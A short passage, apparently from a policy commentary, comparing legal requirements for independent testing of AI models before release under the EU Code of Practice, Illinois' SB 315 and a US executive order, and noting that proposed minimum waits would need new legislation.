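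No law in force in the European Union or the United States appears to set a minimum number of testing days, and the requirements Charnock and colleagues cite do not include one. The EU Code of Practice requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, as they note, but its 20-business-day standard is not absolute. Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators and to hire an independent auditor each year.

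The 30 days of access in the US executive order on cyber testing are a voluntary maximum, so the waits proposed by annawang and Amodei would need new legislation to bind every developer. Until then, a company can shorten its own wait whenever it likes.
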